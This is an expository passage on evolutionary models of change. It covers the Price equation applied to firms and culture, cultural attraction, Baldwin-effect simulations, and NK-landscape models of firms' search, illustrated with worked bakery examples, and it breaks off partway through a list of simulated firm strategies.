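In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that covers both kinds of change at once, for any trait that a researcher can measure:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄.

For the firms in an industry, the symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is a measured property of a firm, such as its productivity.
- z̄ is the average of *z* across firms, with each firm weighted by its size, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next.
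- *w* is a firm's growth factor, meaning its later size divided by its present size, and w̄ is the average growth factor.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and productivity, which is the average of (*w* − w̄)(*z* − z̄). It is positive if firms with above-average productivity tend to grow faster than average.
- Δ*z* is the change in one firm's own productivity.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of each firm's own change multiplied by its growth factor.

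Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ is the selection term, and E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄ is the within-firm term, which includes whatever the firms have learned.

Price meant the equation to apply far beyond biology. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, recounts examples he gave. A shopper who keeps the red apples from a batch and rejects the green ones raises the average redness, although no apple has reproduced. An apple's *w* is 1 if the shopper keeps it and 0 otherwise. If the apples rot on the way home, the rot goes into the second term. Price also considered *Pictures at an Exhibition*, in which the composer Musorgsky turned 11 of the 400 works in a friend's memorial exhibition into music. With the number of bars each picture inspired as its *w*, one could calculate whether Musorgsky had selected for sad pictures. The full equation, however, requires a trait that both the pictures and the music have.

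Guided variation and biased copying are special cases of the two terms. A recipe scores 1 if it uses the overnight rise and 0 if it does not. When a bakery copies a rival, its new recipe counts as a descendant of the rival's. Biased copying then gives a selection term of *Bp*(1 − *p*) and a second term of zero, while guided variation gives a selection term of zero and a second term of *g*(1 − *p*).

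The amount of change that counts as selection in these terms depends on whether we count recipes or firms. In the table, biased copying raised the share from 0.10 to 0.109. All of this 0.009 gain is selection among recipes, but none of it is selection among firms, because no bakery grew or shrank.

### Two firms

Suppose a town has two bakeries of equal size, measured in hours of work. The laggard makes 10 loaves an hour and the leader makes 20, so the average is 15. Over a year the laggard shrinks by a fifth and the leader grows by a fifth. Their growth factors are 0.8 and 1.2, and w̄ is 1. The selection term is

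½[(−0.2)(−5) + (0.2)(5)] = 1.

If neither bakery changes its methods, the average changes only because their shares of the work change. The leader now does 60 per cent of the work, so the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16.

Now suppose that the laggard also learns to make 4 more loaves an hour. The selection term is still 1, and the within-firm term is

½[(0.8)(4) + (1.2)(0)] = 1.6.

The total gain is 2.6. A direct calculation confirms it, since 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 20 = 17.6.

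If the leader had learned the 4 units instead, the within-firm term would have been 2.4 and the total gain 3.4. The same improvement counts for more in a growing firm because it affects more of the town's bread, so the within-firm term does not measure learning alone. If neither bakery had changed size, the laggard's improvement would have added 2, not 1.6. The 0.4 difference arises because the laggard shrank as it learned. Economists who break down productivity growth in real industries must also decide where to put such combined effects.

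### How learning changes later selection

The first year's learning also affects how much selection can do in the second. Calculating this effect requires a rule for growth. Suppose each bakery's growth factor is 1 plus 0.04 times the amount by which its productivity exceeds the town's size-weighted average (a negative amount if it falls short). This rule fits the first year, when the bakeries were 5 units below and above the average and grew by factors of 0.8 and 1.2. The selection term is then always 0.04 times the variance of productivity. At the start of the second year, the laggard has 40 per cent of the work and the leader 60 per cent.

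| What happened in the first year | Productivities | Average | Variance | Next selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learned | 10 and 20 | 16.0 | 24.00 | 0.96 |
| The laggard gained 4 | 14 and 20 | 17.6 | 8.64 | 0.35 |
| The leader gained 4 | 10 and 24 | 18.4 | 47.04 | 1.88 |
| Both gained 4 | 14 and 24 | 20.0 | 24.00 | 0.96 |

Learning by the lagging bakery narrows the gap between the two and cuts the next selection term by almost two-thirds. Learning by the leading bakery widens the gap and nearly doubles the term. Equal learning by both leaves the term unchanged. Whether deliberate improvement weakens selection therefore depends on which firms improve. Learning should tend to weaken selection if struggling firms search hardest, as they do in Nelson and Winter's models, and to strengthen it if successful firms can fund more research. The weakening resembles the hiding effect in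 biology, in which learning makes individuals with different inherited traits perform alike.

Progress can be just as fast, or faster, when selection is weaker. With no further learning in the second year, the town where the laggard learned ends up with an average of about 17.9, compared with 17.0 in the town where nobody did. Selection adds less in the first town because learning has already produced some of the improvement.

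These forecasts depend on the growth rule, an assumption that is not part of the Price equation. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that the equation re-expresses a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one. If customers stopped caring about price in the second year, the covariance could fall to zero however far apart the bakeries were.

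### Cultural attraction

The biased-copying equation assumes that a bakery that copies the overnight rise ends up with exactly what it saw. Dan Sperber, Nicolas Claidière, Olivier Morin and other researchers think this is the wrong starting point for most of culture. In their theory of cultural attraction, people reconstruct what they see or hear with the help of memory, prior knowledge and taste, and seldom duplicate it. Many people's reconstructions drift in the same direction, and the forms on which they converge are called "attractors".

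Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, describes a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. Repeatedly copying the copies eventually produces a black sheet, and from then on the machine seems to work perfectly because every new copy is also black. A tradition may likewise stay the same for centuries because it suits the people who pass it on, even if they are poor copyists. Morin does not claim that cultural transmission is especially inaccurate. The same habits of memory that distort some legends may preserve an easily remembered one almost word for word.

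Sperber concluded that strong attractors would swamp the effects of selective copying. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted his psychological premises for the sake of argument and showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. In their model, each person's belief is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, 0 is the belief that the Moon is a conscious being and 1 is the belief that it is a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but hard to keep in mind, so a learner who observes one adopts a belief closer to the nearer end of the scale. Learners also slightly prefer teachers with higher numbers.

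Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose beliefs were at first spread evenly across the range. Each act of learning moved a belief halfway to an attractor, and the preference among teachers was a tenth as strong. The beliefs soon gathered at the two ends. After that the attractors had almost no further effect, and the weak preference gradually brought nearly everyone to 1. Selection thus decided which of the beliefs favoured by the attractors spread. Henrich and Boyd suggest that farm contracts in Illinois may have similar attractors. Nearly all of them divide the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour, even where land quality varies widely.

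This is a sound answer to the claim that strong attraction always makes selection irrelevant, but it requires at least two attractors and learners who stay near the one they started from. With only one attractor, there would be no alternatives to select between. If many learners crossed from 0 to 1 by themselves, the crossing would act like guided variation and could cause most of the change. Chance can also determine the outcome if the population is small or the preference is very weak.

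### Mesoudi's comparison

In 2021 Mesoudi compared cultural selection with the consistent changes that learners make, which he calls biased transformation. He prefers this term to "attraction" because some writers include in attraction a tendency to follow the majority, which is a form of selective copying. He also treats guided variation as an early model of biased transformation.

In Mesoudi's first simulation, everyone has a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting at around 10. In each round, a new set of people copy either the person with the highest value or someone at random, then alter what they copied. The alterations can be purely random or biased upwards. Either selective copying or upward alterations will take the population to 100, so the rise alone does not show which process caused it. He finds the same ambiguity in a study of European portraits, in which sitters increasingly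 looked directly at the viewer. Painters may have changed the style they learned, or preferred to copy portraits that already had a direct gaze.

Population size may help distinguish selection from transformation. Selective copying works faster in a larger population, which contains more variation and so a better best example to copy. Upward alterations work at the same speed in any population because each person makes them alone. Mesoudi suggests that kinds of culture affected by population size, such as technology, may depend more on selection, and others, such as folk tales, more on transformation. The evidence is mixed even for technology. His 2017 review cites a study in which larger Pacific islands had more complex tools, but also research in which environmental risk rather than population size predicted tool complexity.

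Similarity between societies is also poor evidence of whether biased transformation or selection spread a practice. Mesoudi's second simulation has one intuitive practice with no benefits, such as blood-letting, and three lines of increasingly useful alternatives, which could stand for herbal medicine, drugs and surgery. All three simulated groups settled on the intuitive practice under biased transformation alone, but developed different alternatives under selection alone. When a few people also moved between groups, selection led every group to the same best alternative. The history of a practice can help distinguish these cases, because selection should leave behind a series of earlier, less effective versions.

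The sound holes of violins provide such a series. They changed from circles in the tenth century to the modern *f* shape in the eighteenth, and became much better at projecting sound. A study that Mesoudi describes found that the changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of workmanship, which suggests that makers copied the instruments that happened to sound best. In the early nineteenth century, Félix Savart and François Chanot designed violins on scientific principles, with shapes well outside the usual range. Their violins sounded worse, and the designs died out. But a cautious maker would also try small changes on purpose, and two failures are too few to show that planning could not have helped.

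The evidence on blood-letting favours transformation. In experiments, people who passed on a story about an accidental cut sometimes turned it into a story about a medical treatment. Selection for good results is also unlikely to explain the practice, since the treatment doesn't work. Mesoudi concludes that both processes occur but vary in importance. He expects selection to matter most where good solutions are hard to see, as in complex technology, and transformation where people find the favoured form intuitive.

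That would fit poorly with much of a firm's deliberate change. A manager who has studied a problem may see a solution that is not intuitive to anyone else. Mesoudi allows for something like this when he notes that individual learning is more flexible than a universal habit of mind and can lead societies in different directions if their conditions differ. But he also says that transformation can't easily accumulate by itself, since it is limited by what one person can work out. His simulations do not address whether this limit applies to organised research, in which many people share the work and build on old results.

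### Why attraction differs from guided variation

Alberto Acerbi and Mesoudi argued in 2015 that cultural attraction is much the same as guided variation, since in both, individuals change culture in non-random directions. Morin, who wrote the study of portraits, concedes that his data fit both selection and transformation, and that the answer may depend on whether one counts portraits or painters.

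Morin nevertheless rejects the reduction, because Boyd and Richerson's model treats individual learning and copying as separate processes. In the model, individual learning produces new variants without help from others, and copying transmits them unchanged. The more people rely on one, the less they can rely on the other. Morin's counterexample is the copying of manuscripts by medieval monks. Many errors in surviving texts began as a copyist's attempt to restore what he took to be the right spelling or meaning. Copyists were probably often right, and their corrections repaired earlier mistakes. The same skill therefore sometimes preserved the text and sometimes altered it. Copying also improved the skill, since a monk who had written a word many times was more likely to notice when it was misspelled.

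An experienced baker's apprentice who hears "two spoons of salt" when the teacher said "one" may realise that two would be too much, and use one. The apprentice has used judgement to keep the practice as it was. In the guided-variation equation, *g* measures only how often people switch to the better practice, so this counts as perfect copying with no learning. Morin is right that this misdescribes what happened. The equation can still give the correct share of bakeries using each recipe, but a low *g* does not show that people are copying without thinking.

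### What the arithmetic leaves out

With good enough records, the Price equation can separate processes that produce similar trends. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. The songs became simpler at almost the same rate in three cases. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The two terms of the equation distinguish all three cases, and in the third they have opposite signs. But to calculate them, Nettle had to know who had learned from whom.

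Lewens doubts that these links always exist in a usable form. The Price equation requires counting a member's offspring without asking how closely they resemble it. This is easy with deer, because a fast deer's slow calf is still its calf. Claire El Mouden and her colleagues adapted the equation to culture in 2013 by defining a person's cultural fitness as their influence on what others do. Lewens imagines Outgoing Oswald, who shows everyone a mediocre gadget, and Shy Simon, whose excellent gadget nobody sees. People look at Oswald's gadget, decide they can do better, and end up building gadgets just like Simon's.

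If everyone whom Oswald prompted counts as his offspring, the equation shows strong selection for a gadget that nobody wanted and an even larger change in transmission. If they do not count because their gadgets are nothing like his, then resemblance is part of the measure of fitness, and the two terms are no longer separate. On Lewens's account, researchers can either use "cultural selection" loosely or keep to cases where they can count offspring independently, such as the effect of a learned habit on how many children people have.

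This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with firms, because there are records of the hours worked at a bakery this year and last year, even if its bread has changed. It returns when the population consists of recipes, because someone then has to decide which recipes were inspired by which rivals' loaves.

Another of Lewens's examples shows a problem that remains even when the links are clear. Popular bakers invent a technique for light cakes, less popular bakers invent one for heavy cakes, and the followers of each end up using the same technique as their hero. The followers may have copied every movement from a video, or they may have worked the technique out for themselves, with the more talented followers both choosing better heroes and making better discoveries. In both cases the followers match their heroes, so the equation's second term is zero and the whole improvement counts as selection,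 even though in the second case much of it is due to the followers' own skill.

The second term can also be misread. Mesoudi, crediting the biologist Franz Weissing, points out that it includes any change in the members, whether or not they caused it. If the trait is fitness, the selection term is a variance and can never be negative, so any fall in a population's average fitness, such as when its environment gets worse, has to go into the second term. In the same way, a bakery may make fewer loaves an hour because its mill has started to supply poorer flour. The within-firm term would then be negative even though nobody at the bakery had forgotten anything.

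The Price equation is therefore a method of accounting and does not identify causes. In the two-firm example, the selection term would be 1 whether the leader grew because its bread was cheap, because it stood next to the railway station, or because its owner had foreseen where new houses would be built. Deliberate planning can thus contribute to the selection term as well as to the within-firm term.

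Selection can also be hidden in the within-firm term. Suppose the laggard has two shops of equal size, one making 6 loaves an hour and the other 14, which gives its average of 10. The owner closes the worse shop and moves some of the staff to the better one, so the firm shrinks by a fifth overall. Its average rises from 10 to 14, the same gain of 4 that the example attributed to learning, but no one has learned to bake faster. Henrich and Boyd show how to handle such cases by applying the Price equation a second time, inside each group. For the two shops, this attributes the entire gain to selection. The figures would be the same whether the owner closed the worse shop after years of losses or because of a forecast.

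## Models of the Baldwin effect

In the equations above, bakers who found a better recipe kept it and taught it to others. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but learning can still change how its species evolves. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin explained how in 1896, and the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson later named the process the Baldwin effect.

### Baldwin's two steps

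In the first step, conditions change, and the individuals that can learn the behaviour they now need survive and breed. Baldwin, in *A New Factor in Evolution*, imagined creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Some discover that they can grip better with the thumb opposite the fingers, and any young that fail to learn the new grip die. In the second step, learners whose inborn movements are already close to the new grip need less practice, so they tend to leave more offspring. After many generations, the species may grip this way by instinct.

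The philosopher David Papineau describes the Baldwin effect as a Darwinian mechanism that mimics Lamarckism. No parent passes on what it has learned, so the child of a skilled gripper starts with the movements its parent was born with and has to learn the grip again. New inborn movements still arise blindly, and learning only changes which of them selection favours.

Baldwin thought learning shelters a species from natural selection, giving it time to evolve an instinct for the learned behaviour. But if learners do just as well as animals born with the instinct, selection does not favour the instinct. Baldwin answered that an instinct is still useful in ways that a learned habit is not. Much of the later modelling concerns how large that advantage is.

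### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

The computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated 1,000 individuals, each with 20 genes that each controlled one connection in a simple brain. Only one combination of connections was useful. A gene could be right, wrong or open, and if it was open, the individual set the connection by learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter wrong and half open.

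Each individual makes up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it sets all its switches at random, and stops if it finds the winning combination, which it can recognise. Its fitness is 1 plus 19 times the fraction of the 1,000 trials it leaves unused. An individual born with all 20 genes right scores 20. One that never finds the combination scores 1, and a single wrong gene makes finding it impossible. Fitter individuals are more likely to mate, and each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. The child inherits open genes as open, whatever its parents learned.

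Without learning, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and all but one score 1. An individual with 19 right genes does no better than one with none, so selection has no reason to prefer it. Hinton and Nowlan compare the problem to looking for a needle in a haystack. Learning changes this for individuals that have no wrong genes. The fitness formula gives them these averages:

| Open genes (all others right) | Average fitness |
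|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 19.7 |
| 0 | 20 |

Each additional right gene halves the number of settings to search, so the individual succeeds sooner and more often. Fitness now rises gradually toward the winning combination, and selection can favor each step. Suppose that one individual learns to set its seventh switch while another is born with that gene right. The first passes on an open gene, and the second passes on the right one. The second tends to have more children, so the right gene spreads even though nothing learned is inherited.

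In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, only about three individuals in a thousand start with no wrong genes. Belew reran the simulation in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* and found that little happened at first, because the few successful learners mated with individuals that carried wrong genes, and their children usually failed. Once two successful learners mated, their descendants took over within a few generations. Wrong genes disappeared first, and then right genes replaced many of the open ones. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

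Baldwin's second step remained unfinished. In Belew's runs, about 30 per cent of the genes were still open when progress stalled, and that share had barely changed after 500 generations. As the table shows, fitness barely rises near the top of the slope. Going from six open genes to five raises it by only about 3 per cent, because an individual with six already finds the answer quickly.

### How much learning contributed

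Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that mating would break up the winning combination even if it appeared, leaving each winner with fewer than one winning child on average. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that this argument is mistaken. If a winner supplies all but the last gene, a random mate has a one-in-two chance of supplying the missing one. If the winner supplies all but the last two, the chance is one in four, and so on. Averaged over the 19 places where the genes can be cut, the chance of a winning child is about 1 in 19. But a winner is 20 times as fit as anyone else, so it can expect about 20/19 winning children from the matings in which it supplies the first part of the child's genes. Counting the matings in which it supplies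 the second part brings the total to about two.

Santos and colleagues then simulated 1,000 individuals without learning, starting with half the genes right and half wrong. The winning combination took over completely in about 17 per cent of runs, after an average of 174 generations.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, pointed out that the original runs showed only the unsurprising result that selection favours open genes over wrong ones. The full effect also requires right genes to replace the open ones. They ran the simulation with learning many times, continuing each run until every individual was identical. The winning combination took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. By extending a curve fitted to easier cases, they estimated that the chance would be about 1 in 10 million for a population with the same starting genes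 but no useful learning.

Learning thus seems to make no difference to the chance of success in one comparison and a million-fold difference in the other, because the comparisons treat the open half of the genes differently. Santos and colleagues in effect replaced them with equal numbers of right and wrong genes, so half of all genes were right. In the later comparison, an open gene was as useless as a wrong one if its owner couldn't learn, so only a quarter of the genes were right. Learning therefore helps enormously when the right genes are rare, and little or not at all when they are common enough for mating to bring them together. When Fontanari and Santos made open genes rare and right ones common, learning lowered the chance of success.

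Santos and colleagues also found that a population of 100,000 individuals without learning does about as well as the original population, which makes up to a million learning trials per generation. One extra individual is therefore worth about ten trials, although Hinton and Nowlan had suggested that a trial could be almost as valuable as a new organism. Learning can still require fewer resources, since a trial usually takes far less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce an organism. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, found that cooperation can speed up a similar search, because it too gives value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

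### The hiding effect

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have trouble finding a path. If fitness already rises step by step, learning may hinder evolution. A simulation by the biologist Daniel Papaj shows how. In the simulation, insects have to adapt to a new host plant, and each inherits a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. Every learning trial moves the response part of the way towards 1, and fitness depends on the average response over the insect's life.

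In an example that uses values from Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff's *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (2009), one insect is born with a response of 0.2 and another with 0.8. Without learning, their fitnesses are 0.36 and 0.96, so the second has almost three times as many offspring. After 100 trials, learning has raised their fitnesses to 0.98 and nearly 1. The second insect's advantage has shrunk to less than 2 per cent, although the inherited difference is unchanged.

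Giles Mayley named this the hiding effect some years later. He also found the opposite effect. According to *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), his simulations showed that learning can guide evolution across rugged landscapes, where many combinations of genes are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, challenged the general claim that learning speeds up evolution. She argued that the models supporting it rely on an extreme case in which one form is highly fit and all others are equally bad. In most of her own simulations, as summarised in *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, the ability to adjust slowed evolution towards the best form. When the fitness penalty for adjusting was small, adjustment protected inferior individuals from selection, and when the penalty was large, it gave little advantage.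 The results also depended on the starting population.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning first guides selection by revealing which individuals are close to the answer, and later hides the difference between those with a few open genes and those with none.

### When learning speeds selection

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, found a general condition that explains why the models disagree. The three gave it a simpler form in 2009. Let *x* be an individual's inherited quality, *f*(*x*) its fitness without learning and *f*ₗ(*x*) its fitness with learning. The proportional gain from learning is

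*g*(*x*) = *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*(*x*).

Learning speeds up selection if *g* rises with *x*, slows it down if *g* falls, and has no effect if *g* is constant.

Suppose that half of a population is weak and half is strong. Without learning, weak individuals have 2 offspring each and strong ones have 3, so the strong kind makes up 60 per cent of the next generation. Four kinds of learning change the result as follows:

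| Effect of learning | Offspring, weak and strong | Proportional gain, weak and strong | Strong share of next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain half as much again | 3 and 4.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 60% |
| The strong gain more | 3 and 6 | 1.5 and 2 | 67% |
| Both gain one offspring | 3 and 4 | 1.5 and 1.33 | 57% |
| The weak gain more | 4 and 4.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 53% |

In the third row, both kinds gain the same number of offspring, but selection slows because one more offspring is a larger proportional gain for the weaker kind. In the earlier two-firm example, equal learning left selection unchanged because growth there depended on absolute differences in productivity. Anyone applying the condition to firms therefore has to know how a firm's performance affects its growth.

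In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning does nothing for individuals with a wrong gene, but it raises the fitness of those with a few open genes and no wrong ones almost twentyfold. In Papaj's model, it raises the weaker insect's fitness 2.7 times and the stronger one's by only 4 per cent. The condition therefore explains why learning helped selection in one model and hindered it in the other. It is reliable for one generation at a time, in populations climbing a single slope, but it can't be used to predict how long a population will take to cross a valley to a higher peak. *Influence of learning on range expansion and adaptation to novel habitats* notes that faster selection requires rather special assumptions about learning or fitness.

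In an experiment on fruit flies, learning sped up genetic change in one case and slowed it down in another. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, describes the experiment as the first direct evidence that learning can have either effect. Frederic Mery and Kawecki let flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange and bred only from the eggs on one of the fruits. In some lines, they first made the other fruit bitter so that the flies could learn to avoid it. After 23 generations, they measured the flies' inborn preferences without the bitter taste. Selection for pineapple had raised the preference for it from 42 to 48 per cent without learning and to 55 per cent with learning. Selection for orange had raised the preference for it from 58 to 72 per cent without learning, but only to 66 per cent with learning.

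Paenke and colleagues suggest that flies with a middling preference gain most from learning. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Their simulation reproduced both results, but they chose the shape of the gain curve to fit this explanation and tuned its steepness. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation could work but doesn't rule out others.

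### Whether firms need the second step

Baldwin expected his second step to matter less in humans. He used "social heredity" for skills that the young acquire by imitation and instruction, and observed that some of these never become inborn. He thought that social learning in animals mainly gives instincts time to evolve, while in humans it becomes the main form of inheritance, and fixed instincts break up to leave more room for learning.

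Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, simulated the Baldwin effect with a model based on Hinton and Nowlan's. Each gene either guarantees a useful trait or gives the individual some probability of learning it. Selection made traits inborn most often when they were important, hard to learn or necessary for other traits. But when individuals could also learn from the population, common traits became easier to acquire. Being born with them then gave little advantage, and genetic change could stop or even reverse.

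The second step is even less necessary in firms because another shop can copy the improved recipe and start with it. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the right gene has to be present already in another individual and then spread over many generations. They point out that writing learned traits back into genes would be very hard even if biology allowed it, because it would require working out which genetic change produces the desired trait. A recipe is easier to edit because it already describes what the baker does. But some skills are hard to write down. A baker who judges dough by touch may be unable to explain how, so each apprentice has to spend time and effort learning the skill again.

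A full Baldwin effect could occur in a chain of bakeries with an unusually rigid head office. Suppose each branch has a manual that fixes some settings and leaves the manager to find the others by trial and error. Head office copies the manuals of the most profitable branches but never asks what their managers have learned. Manuals that fix more settings correctly would spread because their branches would become profitable sooner. Head office would not need this process if managers could report the settings they had found.

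### Models of organisations

In *Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation*, Levinthal and Marino (2013) built a model much like this chain. An organisation has 20 practices, each with a stored template of 20 elements. Staff start from the template and change the practice one element at a time. From time to time, the organisation copies the templates whose practices perform best and discards others. It measures performance after staff have adapted the practice, but copies the original template without their changes.

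A key number in the model is the probability that staff evaluate a change before adopting it. They keep an evaluated change only if it improves performance, but keep an unevaluated one whatever its effect. When staff evaluated half of their changes in a stable environment, organisations that selected among their templates generally did better with rigid practices than with adaptable ones, because adaptation hid the quality of the templates and also introduced harmful changes. The Baldwin effect appeared only when the environment was stable and staff evaluated nearly every change. Adaptation then improved both current performance and the stored templates.

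In a changing environment with strong selection and some random mutation of templates, adaptable practices performed better if staff evaluated more than about 60 per cent of changes, or 85 per cent when the elements of a practice depended heavily on one another. But the templates did not improve, because practices had changed so much that good performance gave little indication of which templates they had started from.

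These results show how flexibility can leave an organisation with poor written procedures even when its staff perform well. But they depend on the assumption that staff can never write an improvement back into the template, a ban that most firms don't impose. If staff could do so, a poor template that led to a good practice would become a good template, and much of the hiding effect would disappear. The model therefore fits knowledge that staff can't record, or rules that a firm refuses to revise, better than it fits ordinary recipes. It also deals with selection among practices within one organisation, whereas Levinthal and Posen model selection among firms.

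Earlier, Bruderer and Singh (1996) applied a genetic algorithm to organisational routines in *Organizational evolution, learning, and selection* and found that adaptation and selection influence each other. According to Levinthal and Marino, their model rewards only a single combination, like Hinton and Nowlan's, so it starts with the kind of problem where learning is most likely to help. McKelvey and Oh argue that the Baldwin effect plays a role in economic and organisational change. They define it as learning that helps an organism survive a major change during its lifetime, which covers only the first of Baldwin's steps. Many firms have adapted to survive a crisis, but this doesn't show that selection later reduced their need to learn.

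### What carries over

Three assumptions of the biological models often fail for firms. The first is that what an individual inherits stays fixed throughout its life, whereas a firm can rewrite its routines at any time. The second is that every individual must spend time and energy learning again. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* explains that this gives an advantage to animals that need to learn less. A bakery can discover the overnight rise once and then use it for years, although it may have to train new staff repeatedly. The third is that generations are separate. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, all parents disappear at once and their children start again from their genes, while a bakery may keep its recipes and most of its staff from one year to the next.

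The condition on proportional gains does not depend on this biology, so it can be applied to firms if researchers can identify what firms carry over and how learning changes their growth. For example, if help from suppliers and trade schools mostly benefits the weakest bakeries, it should keep poor recipes in use for longer.

Selection may also act on the capacity to learn. Fontanari and Santos added a gene that set the maximum number of trials, anywhere from 1 to 2,000. In runs where the winning combination took over, selection favoured high limits, although a limit of about 256 gives the population its best chance of reaching that combination. The fitness formula partly builds in this preference, because each trial reduces fitness less when the limit is higher. This feature does not carry over to a firm such as a bakery, which does not pay less for flour because it plans more experiments.

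An advantage in learning may not last if others can copy the results. A bakery that invents a better loaf every year gains little if its rivals sell the same loaf within a week, and a rival that copies well may survive without inventing anything.

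## Simulations of firms that search and plan

In the simulated industry in Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, firms can invent techniques or copy them. A firm's technique fixes how much labour and capital it needs for each unit of output. A firm looks for a new technique only if it earns less than 16 per cent on its capital. It either draws one at random, with techniques close to its own more likely to turn up, or looks at what another firm does, with widely used techniques more likely to be noticed. It switches only if the new technique would cost less at current wages. Firms invest the profits left after dividends, so profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink.

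Nelson and Winter gave this industry starting conditions like those of the American economy in 1909 and compared its history with the economist Robert Solow's figures for 1909 to 1949. In the simulation, output per worker, wages and capital per worker all rose at broadly realistic rates. Solow had explained the same trends with a production function, a formula that relates the economy's output to its labour and capital, and assumed that firms choose the best point on it. Nelson and Winter's model has no such formula and no firm that maximises profit, yet a standard production function fitted the simulated figures almost perfectly. A good fit to aggregate data therefore can't show whether firms maximise profit.

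The search in this model, which Nelson and Winter called Lamarckian, is only partly directed. Suppose that a batch of bread takes 10 hours of labour and 5 units of capital, and that a struggling bakery happens to find a technique that takes 8 hours and 6 units. If an hour costs £1 and a unit of capital £3, the old technique costs £25 and the new one £26, so the bakery rejects it. If wages double, the costs are £35 and £34, and the bakery adopts it. Higher wages make labour-saving techniques more likely to pass the cost comparison but no more likely to be found, so the random draws are blind while the changes that firms put into practice are directed. Imitation also adds some direction, because widely used techniques are often those that helped earlier users to grow.

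### Landscapes of interdependent choices

A firm can easily compare costs when it changes one thing and nothing else depends on it. Many later simulations use the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised for genes, to represent choices that affect one another. *N* is the number of choices a firm makes, and *K* is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. For each choice, the computer draws a random value between 0 and 1 for every combination of options the firm could select for that choice and the *K* others. The firm's performance is the average of the values for the options it selects across its *N* choices.

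Suppose that a bakery makes three choices and that each affects the value of the other two, so *N* is 3 and *K* is 2. These invented figures give the performance of all eight combinations:

| Dough and oven | Short rise | Overnight rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dough, moderate oven | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Wet dough, moderate oven | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary dough, hot oven | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Wet dough, hot oven | 0.45 | 0.80 |
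| Average | 0.44 | 0.60 |

A bakery that uses ordinary dough, a moderate oven and a short rise scores 0.50. Any single change makes its bread worse, so a baker who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay with this recipe. Changing all three would raise the score to 0.80. Researchers picture performance as height on a landscape, where the original recipe is a low peak and the recipe with all three changes is a high one. When *K* is zero there is only one peak, and as *K* rises there are usually more.

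Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave simulated firms a crude mental map of such a landscape. The map covers only some of the choices and rates each option by its average performance across all settings of the choices it leaves out. If a baker thinks only about rising time, the map is the bottom row of the table, which gives 0.44 for a short rise and 0.60 for an overnight one. The baker switches to the overnight rise, and performance first drops from 0.50 to 0.45. But wetter dough and a hotter oven now each improve it, and trial and error leads to 0.80. Gavetti and Levinthal found that even crude maps were powerful guides to early search and usefully narrowed the later search by experience.

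A mistaken map can narrow search just as effectively. If the baker wrongly believes that a short rise is better and never questions this, experience with dough and ovens will never lift the bakery above 0.50. A new map can help by drawing attention to choices that the old one left out. However, Gavetti and Levinthal found that firms could also lose the know-how that went with the old map. For example, a new manager who thinks mainly about ovens may spot an improvement that the previous one missed, but abandon a way of handling dough that only makes sense with a long rise.

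### When selection removes the wrong firms

The baker with the good map had to bake worse bread for a while, and the bakery might have closed during that time. Levinthal and Posen simulated how often selection removes firms that would later have done well. Each firm makes 20 yes-or-no choices, in two blocks of 10 that could represent research and marketing. The value of each choice depends on five others in its own block and about two in the other block. Each run has 200 firms and lasts 100 periods, and each firm tries to improve twice per period.

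The firms follow one of four fixed strategies:

- **Baseline** firms pick any of the 20 choices at random, change it, and find out what happens. If performance falls, they change back in the next period. This is on-line evaluation, which Levinthal and Posen call blind.
- **Integrated** firms also pick from all 20 choices at random, but they judge each change off-line and make it only if it would raise the firm's performance.
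- **Parallel** firms have two departments, each of which makes one attempt per period and judges it off-line by its own block's results.
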